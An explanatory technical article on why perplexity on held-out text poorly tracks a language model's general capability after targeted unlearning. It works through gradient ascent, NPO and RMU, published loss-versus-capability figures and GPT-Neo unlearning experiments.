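# Why perplexity is a weak proxy for the general capability of language models after targeted unlearning

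## What perplexity measures and what targeted unlearning changes

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text, with lower values meaning better prediction. Targeted unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge, such as the contents of a novel or a protocol for rebuilding a virus, and keeps everything else. A common way to check that the rest is intact is to compare the changed model's perplexity on ordinary text with that of the original. This check is quick but weak, because perplexity can rise in a model that still answers questions as well as before, and can barely change in a model that has completely lost an ability.

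### From next-token prediction to perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities that add up to one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond, where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are all likely to follow "so beautifully" but *refrigerator* is not.

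To score such a prediction one looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and takes minus its natural logarithm. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.1 costs 2.3, one in a million costs 13.8, and there is no ceiling. The average of this cost over a text is the log loss, which many papers call cross-entropy loss and which has the unit nat. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log loss:

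$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\,\text{log loss}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th token and $N$ the number of tokens. Take the text "The pond is blue." and suppose that a model gives its five tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Minus natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| pond | 0.01 | 4.605 |
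| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| blue | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 9.433. Dividing by five gives a log loss of 1.887 nats, or a perplexity of about 6.6. This is usually interpreted as the model choosing between 6.6 equally likely tokens at every step. Nearly half of the total loss comes from the word "pond".

In practice, researchers measure perplexity on held-out text, which they set aside for testing. They often take it from WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles, or from the Pile or OpenWebText, two large collections of web text and other documents.

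Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text and the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that tokenization directly affects the result. Suppose that, in the example, another tokenizer treats "blue." as one token, and a model gives it probability 0.08, the product of 0.10 and 0.80. The sentence is then as probable as before, but the total of 9.433 is spread over four tokens instead of five, so the perplexity rises to 10.6. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which proposes a correction, found sizeable effects of this kind across 19 models. Unlearning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so comparing one model before and after avoids this problem as long as the test text stays the same.

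### Why people unlearn, and the common objective

One motive for targeted unlearning is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists it among the main legal reasons for unlearning. Another motive is copyright. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. The third is to remove hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They argue that a model without this knowledge is safer even if a user gets past its refusals.

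The clean solution would be to train the model again without the offending text. For models with billions of parameters the cost rules this out, and so developers adjust the existing weights. They work with two collections of text. The forget set holds the text or questions whose influence is to go. The retain set holds other text that keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place during the adjustment. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the objective that most methods share as

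$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \ell_f(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}_f$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model forgets, the retain loss $\ell_r$ rises as the model drifts on retained text, and the number $\gamma$ sets how much the drift counts.

The retain loss comes in several forms. It can be the ordinary log loss on the retain set, in which case unlearning directly optimizes the quantity from which perplexity is computed, at least for text like the retain set. It can also be the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities are from the old model's. Methods differ more in the forget loss.

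### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the log loss by following its gradient downhill. Gradient ascent reverses the direction on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, so can this loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point to a second trouble. The gradient does not shrink once the model has forgotten an example, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last. On TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, they watched the model's general performance drop quickly to zero under plain gradient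 ascent while the outputs turned to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

The loss also doesn't distinguish the knowledge to be removed from the words around it. In a question such as "Who is the author of …?", only the title and the name carry that knowledge, but gradient ascent on the full text lowers the probability of the common words as well. Ren and colleagues connect this to a finding that retain sets with similar sentence patterns protect a model better, because the retain loss raises the probability of the same common words again.

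Probability that leaves one token has to go somewhere. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works out the simplest case, in which all other tokens keep their proportions to each other. If the target token had probability $p_t$ and the runner-up $p_s$, then once the target is down to zero the runner-up has

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

If unlearning removes a target token that had probability 0.6 and rescales the other probabilities proportionally, a runner-up that had probability 0.3 rises to 0.75. If the runner-up is a synonym of the target, the model still expresses the same fact with a different word.

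Fixed proportions are an idealisation, and probably an optimistic one. A gradient step that lowers $\ln p_t$ raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its probability, so likely tokens gain on unlikely ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and says it grows stronger when the suppressed token is already improbable, as it is when gradient ascent runs for too long.

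In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report both outcomes after unlearning a tenth of TOFU from a small Llama model. They generated its answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about an invented author's parents by repeating the word "always". Another question asked what language an author writes in. After NPO, a gentler method, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still correctly answered English, in a shorter sentence.

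### Negative preference optimization

NPO, short for negative preference optimization, is the repair that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed for gradient ascent. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

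The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the answer becomes less probable, the ratio and the loss both approach zero, the lowest value the loss can take.

The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. At the start of training, the model and the reference model agree, so the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 0.18 for an answer at a tenth of its original probability and 0.02 for one at a hundredth, so it shrinks as the model forgets. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

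Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic classifier, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with this. NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that forgot a tenth of TOFU to a meaningful degree and largely preserved general performance. However, NPO still lowers the probability of particular answers, and the bound on its loss does not prevent the remaining probability from going to a paraphrase, as the example of the author who writes in English shows.

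### Representation misdirection

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) leaves output probabilities out of its loss altogether. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws the contrast in these terms: NPO works in output space, RMU on the hidden representations. These are the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. The method comes from the WMDP paper, and its loss is

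$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the activations of the updated and original models at one chosen layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the activations should go. On hazardous text, the first term pushes the activations towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little usable information. The second term keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values. Li and colleagues used WikiText as the retain set and updated only three layers.

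This affects the next-token probabilities indirectly. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, argued mathematically that the logits on forget-set topics should become more random. They then had a model write 30 tokens in answer to each of 3,260 questions from WMDP and recorded the highest logit at every step. After RMU, the highest logits were lower and less spread out, which they interpreted as a loss of confidence. This is plausible, but the highest logit alone isn't enough to show it, because a probability depends on the gaps between logits. They also found that increasing $c$ removed more of the hazardous knowledge and, past a point, much of the model's general knowledge as well.

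### Three questions about an unlearned model

Papers on unlearning report many numbers, and it is easy to take an answer to one question for an answer to another.

Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has forgotten the target. On the biology questions in WMDP, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Such a score can overstate how much the model has forgotten. In a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of steps before its answer, Wang and colleagues found that 19.7% of the chains still revealed relevant information after RMU. Some papers also measure forgetting by perplexity on the forget set, where a high value counts as success.

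Evaluators also check whether unlearning has left the rest of the model intact. They compare the model with the original on matters outside the target, and treat a rise in perplexity on held-out text as a warning. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have forgotten its target but would fail this test completely. "Intact" can mean strictly that the model's probabilities hardly change on unrelated prompts, or more loosely that it performs unrelated tasks as well as before, even if its probabilities have changed. General capability is intact in the looser sense when that performance is preserved, and any loss of it through unlearning is collateral damage.

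Ren and colleagues define ideal unlearning as minimising the distance between the unlearned model's output distribution and that of a model retrained without the forget set. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that none of the method families they reviewed meets this standard. Testing for it requires a retrained model, which researchers usually have only when the knowledge to be removed came from a short extra round of training, as in TOFU. The retrained model would also differ from the original on text outside the forget set. Trained on less data, it might predict closely related text slightly worse, so equal perplexity before and after unlearning does not prove that the unlearned model matches the retrained one.

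### Why perplexity is the convenient check

Perplexity needs no labels because the correct answer is always the next word in the text, so any folder of articles can serve as a test. For a benchmark, someone has to write or collect questions with known answers. The 4,157 questions in WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or close to $50 each. A benchmark suite combines several sets of such tasks, which multiplies the effort.

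Perplexity also takes little compute to measure. A model can score every token of a passage in a single pass because the passage already exists. Generating an answer normally takes a new pass for each token, and a reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its final answer. A few hundred pages of text yield a hundred thousand or more predictions to average, and anyone with the same model and text can repeat the calculation.

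Finally, perplexity varies smoothly because the probabilities it is computed from shift slightly whenever the weights do. A developer can therefore use it to follow an unlearning run from step to step or to rank two settings that differ only slightly. Accuracy on a hundred questions, by contrast, changes in jumps of one percentage point and may not change at all for a long stretch of the run.

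## Why perplexity tracks capability across newly trained models

Among newly trained models, perplexity is strongly connected with ability, and models that predict text better usually do better at other tasks too. Some of the most detailed data on this came out in late 2026, in an exchange about how to slow the development of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed log loss as a measure of progress that all developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He gave examples of models with the same loss but different abilities.

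Both sources are about base models. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns only to predict the next token. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

### Prediction as compression

Modern AI looks like a collection of separate techniques for separate abilities. Pachocki argues that most of these techniques only harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, the training of a predictor on a very large body of text. He also calls the predictor a compressor, because the two are mathematically equivalent. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have the same language model. The sender can then encode a text with short codes for the tokens that the model expects and long codes for those it does not. Claude Shannon's work on coding implies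 that the best such code spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token with probability $p$, so a text of $N$ tokens shrinks to roughly

$$\text{length in bits} = \frac{N \times \text{log loss}}{\ln 2}$$

For "The pond is blue.", which totals 9.433 nats, this comes to 13.6 bits. A model with a lower log loss on a text therefore compresses it better.

Perplexity tracks ability because much of what people write follows from something else on the page. For example, the last line of a solved equation follows from the lines above it. A model that can do the algebra gives that line a probability near 1, so the line adds almost nothing to its log loss, while a model that can't do it incurs loss on every digit. The same is true of the body of a computer program when its name and inputs already determine what it should do. Any ability that helps to predict some part of the text lowers the log loss a little,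 including abilities that nobody has written a test for.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Pachocki also considers log loss practical because it condenses a wide range of abilities into one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do when the best models approach full marks, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. He suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on log loss, and not cross each one until their understanding and monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

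He also named weaknesses, summarised in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Companies would find it hard to compare their figures. A loss does not translate into a practical test of what a model can do, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how much loss would remain even for a perfect predictor, since some of any text is unpredictable.

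### The OpenAI measurements

Pachocki published the log losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed held-out dataset from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a log loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. This seemingly small drop means that the newer model could compress the same number of tokens to 77% of the length that GPT-3.5 would need. According to Pachocki, models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

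In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the decline, leaving out the unreleased model. Log loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that log loss measures next-token prediction rather than task success, but finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived real-world performance. The chart has no task scores, so it can't show how well loss tracks measured performance. The losses themselves may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not be adjusted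 for this. OpenAI concedes that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

Even if every point on the chart is exact, the relationship between loss and ability has changed over time. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they were released almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The mismatch reversed in 2026. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that loss began falling 4 to 10 times faster, while a broad index of benchmark scores did not speed up as much. A developer who used the 2024 relationship to predict gains in ability from drops in loss would have been wrong in both periods.

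### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan calls log loss an excellent research tool that can, for example, forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, he also considers it a much better guide to capability than training compute, because better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress. His main objection is that log loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

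To show how much this leaves out, he set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which one can compare models over time. 机器之心 gives these values:

| Model | Log loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
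| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measured its models on its own data and in its own units. Their scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. The pattern is clear within each company. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. On this view, good prediction guarantees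 a certain level of ability, and post-training can add a great deal more.

These cases are weaker evidence about unlearning than they seem. Every loss in the table belongs to a base model, while every score belongs to a model that has been through post-training. The loss of o1 after reinforcement learning changed its weights is not among the published figures and may be higher or lower than 0.904. In contrast, someone who checks an unlearned model measures the perplexity of the changed checkpoint. Kaplan's examples therefore show that perplexity measured before post-training doesn't reflect the changes that follow, but they don't show that a second measurement, taken afterwards, would also fail to reflect them. There is some reason to suspect that it would fail in part, since OpenAI says, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning, the written steps of a reasoning model,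 does not reduce perplexity.

Anthropic's newer models make a better advertisement for log loss. 机器之心 reports both numbers for seven models from the second half of the year or just before it:

| Model (2026) | Log loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
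| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation coefficient for these seven pairs is −0.95, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line. On average, a model with a loss 0.01 lower scores about 5.6 points higher. But the models with lower losses also tend to be newer, and Anthropic may have improved its post-training over the same period. The internal model from August and Fable 5.2 differ by only 0.001 in loss, which corresponds to about half a point on the fitted line, but their scores differ by 3.6 points. A correlation over a wide range of losses is weak evidence about two models whose losses are close, as they usually are for a model before and after careful unlearning.

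### From average scores to single tasks

Evidence from public models supported the idea that models that compress text better are more capable before either company released its figures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public language models from different organisations on 12 benchmarks. They found an almost linear relation between a model's average score and how well it compressed text from outside the benchmarks. Most models at that time did not write long chains of reasoning, so measuring only the base model missed less of their ability.

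Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the relation on reasoning models in November 2026 and separated the effect of loss from that of time. He took 19 models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log loss of each one's base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. All the test text was newer than the models' training data. He then fitted a linear equation of the form

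$$\text{capability score} = a - b \times \text{log loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

where the score is the one on Epoch AI's index and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the fit determines. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. This is a good fit, though the 90% belongs to loss and release date together and Ivanov does not say how much loss would explain alone. The constant $c$ came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Two models with equally good base models but release dates a year apart would thus differ by about 7 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress would have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading closed models.

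Ivanov's results also count against another of Ord's objections to the OpenAI chart, that recent models train more heavily on code and would naturally predict code better. Ivanov measured log loss on three mixtures of text (web, code and miscellaneous), and the choice of mixture made little difference to the result. Each mixture contained three datasets, and results agreed less reliably between individual datasets than between mixtures.

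These results all average over many benchmarks, so the peculiarities of single tasks partly cancel out. Performance on a single task is harder to predict. Developers can use well-established formulas to forecast the log loss of a large training run from smaller ones, but they have much more trouble predicting from that loss what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, as saying of the OpenAI chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

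Perplexity is an imperfect predictor of task performance partly because of how tasks are scored. Suppose two models each give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.30, so both have a log loss of 1.20 nats on that answer. One model gives the other options 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so the right answer is its first choice. The other gives 0.45 to a single wrong option and gets the question wrong. The score depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options, which can't be determined from the log loss of the correct answer. Such differences may even out over thousands of varied questions and a wide range of models, but they need not on one narrow task.

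### Variation from training and variation from editing

The models in these comparisons differ in the amount of training text, the number of weights, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. More or better training improves both prediction on nearly every kind of text and performance on most tasks, so loss falls as ability rises. Unlearning instead changes the weights of one trained model in a chosen direction.

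In a hypothetical model with only two adjustable weights, raising the first by one unit lowers the log loss by 0.1 and adds 5 points to a task score. Raising the second by one unit also adds 5 points but doesn't change the loss. Ordinary training raises both weights equally, so across trained models every 0.1 drop in loss comes with a 10-point gain in score, and the correlation is perfect. If someone then edits one of these models to lower only the second weight by one unit, the score falls by 5 points while the loss stays the same.

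Real models have billions of weights, but the same reasoning applies. Write $L$ for the log loss on the test text, $C$ for a smooth measure of capability and $\Delta\theta$ for a small change to the weights. To a first approximation,

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L \cdot \Delta\theta, \qquad \Delta C \approx \nabla C \cdot \Delta\theta$$

where the gradients $\nabla L$ and $\nabla C$ record how strongly each weight affects the two quantities. Unless the gradients lie along the same line, there are changes that alter capability and leave the loss alone, and others that do the reverse. A correlation among trained models shows only that $L$ and $C$ move together along the paths that training takes.

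Unlearning can favour edits after which perplexity no longer tracks capability. When the retain loss is the ordinary log loss, the objective rewards good prediction of retained text but has no term for task performance. If the test text resembles the retain set, unchanged perplexity is partly a sign that the optimisation worked.

Conversely, a capable model can have high perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because giving a token zero probability makes the loss infinite, yet the model could do nearly any job. They present this as a way to cheat a limit on perplexity. 机器之心 describes subtler examples from Kaplan, in which a developer could worsen the loss without weakening the final model by changing how the step size shrinks towards the end of pretraining or by adding a second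 training objective.

Kaplan's lower bound has the same problem. The evidence for it comes from models that reached low loss by learning, but an edit can remove part of what a model learned while the retain loss keeps the average loss steady. That evidence therefore does not show that low perplexity guarantees ability has survived unlearning. Researchers have also found a correlation between perplexity and task scores among edited models, but they had to measure it in those models because results from newly trained models could not have established it.

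## Why perplexity can rise while answers stay the same

A model's answer often depends only on which token or option has the highest probability. That can stay the same while the probabilities, and therefore the perplexity, change. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were the first to report this in unlearned language models. Perplexity rose while benchmark scores hardly changed. They conjectured that unlearning had flattened the probabilities, but their data only partly support this explanation.

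### Gradient ascent on 32 passages

Jang and colleagues experimented on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, in versions with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. They took the forget set from a public challenge on extracting training data, which supplies 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each from the Pile that models reproduce fairly easily. They drew 32 passages at random, ran plain gradient ascent on them without a retain set, and repeated this for five different draws.

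Two measures of recitation determined when unlearning stopped. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model ranks first, given the tokens before them. For extraction likelihood, the model continues the passage from every possible starting point, and the score is the share of ten-token sequences in its continuations that also occur in the original. The passages counted as forgotten once both measures fell to their averages for 10,000 passages the model had never seen. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these thresholds were 33.3% and 5.7%. Unlearning lowered its memorisation accuracy from 92.2% to 30.4% and its extraction likelihood from 67.6% to 1.9% in about 14 passes over the forget set.

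They also recorded an earlier stopping point, when the passages had become harder to extract from GPT-Neo than from OPT. OPT is a family of similar models whose developers removed duplicates from the training text, which makes recitation less likely.

The test of general capability averaged accuracy over nine tasks, most of them multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and mathematics. Four more tasks tested dialogue using the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's reply and a reference reply. Perplexity was measured on 500 samples of held-out text from the Pile and WikiText.

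| Model and stage | Perplexity, Pile | Perplexity, WikiText | Nine tasks (%) | Dialogue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, before | 17.83 | 38.27 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| 125M, earlier stop | 34.02 | 75.24 | 42.6 | 8.0 |
| 125M, full threshold | 577.56 | 1,986.07 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.3B, before | 11.46 | 18.63 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| 1.3B, earlier stop | 15.56 | 20.26 | 49.7 | 11.6 |
| 1.3B, full threshold | 15.83 | 26.82 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
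| 2.7B, before | 10.44 | 16.15 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| 2.7B, earlier stop | 11.32 | 16.84 | 52.3 | 12.5 |
| 2.7B, full threshold | 17.93 | 21.13 | 51.9 | 11.1 |

At the full threshold, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose by 38% on the Pile and 44% on WikiText, while its average on the nine tasks fell by only 0.1 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the Pile rose by 72%, and its average fell by 0.4 points. Someone who looked only at perplexity would probably have rejected both models. Jang and colleagues concluded that perplexity might not be the best measure of general performance, especially after unlearning, and moved the perplexity results to an appendix.

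The earlier stopping point for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo is a clearer example than the one emphasised in the paper. The model's perplexity on the Pile had already risen by 36%, but its average on the nine tasks was only 0.1 points lower and its dialogue score was 0.1 points higher. A perplexity of about 16 on the Pile is also not in itself a sign of a weak model. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT had a perplexity of 19.55 and scored higher than GPT-Neo on both kinds of task, although it was trained on a different mixture of text.

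The drop in scores depended on how many passages the model unlearned at once and on the kind of text. When Jang and colleagues made the 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearn 128 passages at once, its average score dropped to about 44%, but it lost almost nothing when they split the same passages into four groups and unlearned one group after another. After ten passes over eight passages, scores fell by 0.4 points when the model was unlearning emails from the energy company Enron and by 4.5 points when it was unlearning background sections of patents. Jang and colleagues published no perplexities for these runs, so it is unknown whether perplexity could have been used to distinguish the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

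### A flatter distribution with the same top token

Jang and colleagues suspected that gradient ascent was "softening" the probabilities by moving some probability from the likely tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. This would raise perplexity, but the most probable token would usually stay the same, so the model would still give the same answers.

A simple way to flatten a model on purpose is to mix its predictions with a uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, proposed this as a privacy measure, because a uniform distribution reveals nothing about the training data. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model's own prediction keeps the weight $\lambda$, the new probability of a token is

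$$p'(x) = \lambda\,p(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{V}$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is one half and $V$ is 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-Neo's vocabulary. Every token's probability is halved and then raised by 0.00001. The tokens' ranking by probability does not change, so greedy decoding produces the same text as before. Sampling produces very different text, because half of all tokens are now drawn uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary.

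Perplexity barely reflects how bad the sampled text is. Because $p'(x)$ is never less than $\lambda\,p(x)$, a token's loss can rise by at most $-\ln\lambda$, and perplexity can grow by a factor of at most $1/\lambda$. With half-and-half mixing, perplexity at most doubles. For "The pond is blue.", it goes from 6.6 to 13.2. On longer texts the increase can be smaller, because mixing raises the probability of very unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats before mixing and 11.5 afterwards.

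Most measurements come close to this limit. Majmudar and colleagues tested this mixing on a model that fills in blanked-out words. Its perplexity was more than 40% above the original at a weight of 0.7, against a limit of 43%, and about 350% above at 0.2, against a limit of 400%. *DP-Fusion* (2025) reports perplexities of 3.96, 4.75 and 7.11 for weights of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5 on documents from the European Court of Human Rights. Each perplexity multiplied by its weight is about 3.56, as expected at the limit. At a weight of 0.1, the perplexity was 14.15, far below the limit of about 36.

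The formula also shows how much uniform mixing would produce the perplexity increases that Jang and colleagues measured. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model on the Pile, an increase by a factor of 1.38 requires a uniform share of at least 28%, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model requires at least 42%. Uniform mixing could therefore account for these increases without changing any greedy answer, but it would make sampled text mostly unreadable.

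Even exact flattening guarantees the same multiple-choice answer only when a single token decides it. If an option consists of several tokens, its score is the product of their probabilities, and flattening can change which option scores highest. Suppose the two tokens of option A have probabilities 0.9 and 0.00001, and those of option B have 0.004 and 0.003. B's score is a third higher than A's. After an equal mix with the uniform distribution, A's score is more than twice B's, because mixing more than doubles the probability of A's second token relative to its first.

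### What flattening leaves unexplained

On the forget set, gradient ascent changed which tokens the model ranked first, as well as flattening its predictions. Memorisation accuracy measures only how often the correct token is ranked first, so mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution would not change it. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this accuracy fell by 62 percentage points, so the top-ranked token must have changed at more than half of all positions. The conjecture can therefore apply only to text outside the forget set.

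Some top tokens changed there too. In LAMBADA, one of the nine tasks, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got 57.4% of these right before unlearning and between 50.9% and 67.5% in the five runs afterwards. A change that preserved the order of the tokens would have left this score nearly constant. The five runs averaged 62.1%, and this gain hid a small loss on the other eight tasks, whose average fell from 48.8% to 48.2%.

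The dialogue scores are harder to reconcile with unchanged answers. At the full threshold, the 1.3-billion model's average F1 fell from 11.5 to 8.5, and all five runs scored below the original model. F1 is a crude measure, since a good reply can use different words from the reference, but a drop of a quarter in the average is hard to dismiss. If the replies came from greedy decoding, flattening cannot explain the drop, because it would have left every reply unchanged. If the model sampled its replies, flattening could explain the drop, but then it also made the model worse at conversation, and the rise in perplexity was a valid sign of that. In either case, the higher perplexity may reflect damage that the nine tasks did not measure.

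Between the two stopping points, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points of dialogue F1 and nothing on the nine tasks. Its perplexity rose from 20.26 to 26.82 on WikiText but only from 15.56 to 15.83 on the Pile. Most of the increase on the Pile had come earlier, while the dialogue and task scores were both within a tenth of a point of their original values. For this model, the rise on the Pile was therefore a false alarm, while the rise on WikiText was a useful warning. The 2.7-billion-parameter model is closer to a false alarm on both corpora. Its perplexity rose sharply on both between the two stopping points, yet its dialogue F1 finished at 11.1, against 11.5 originally, and two of its five runs ended above where they had started.

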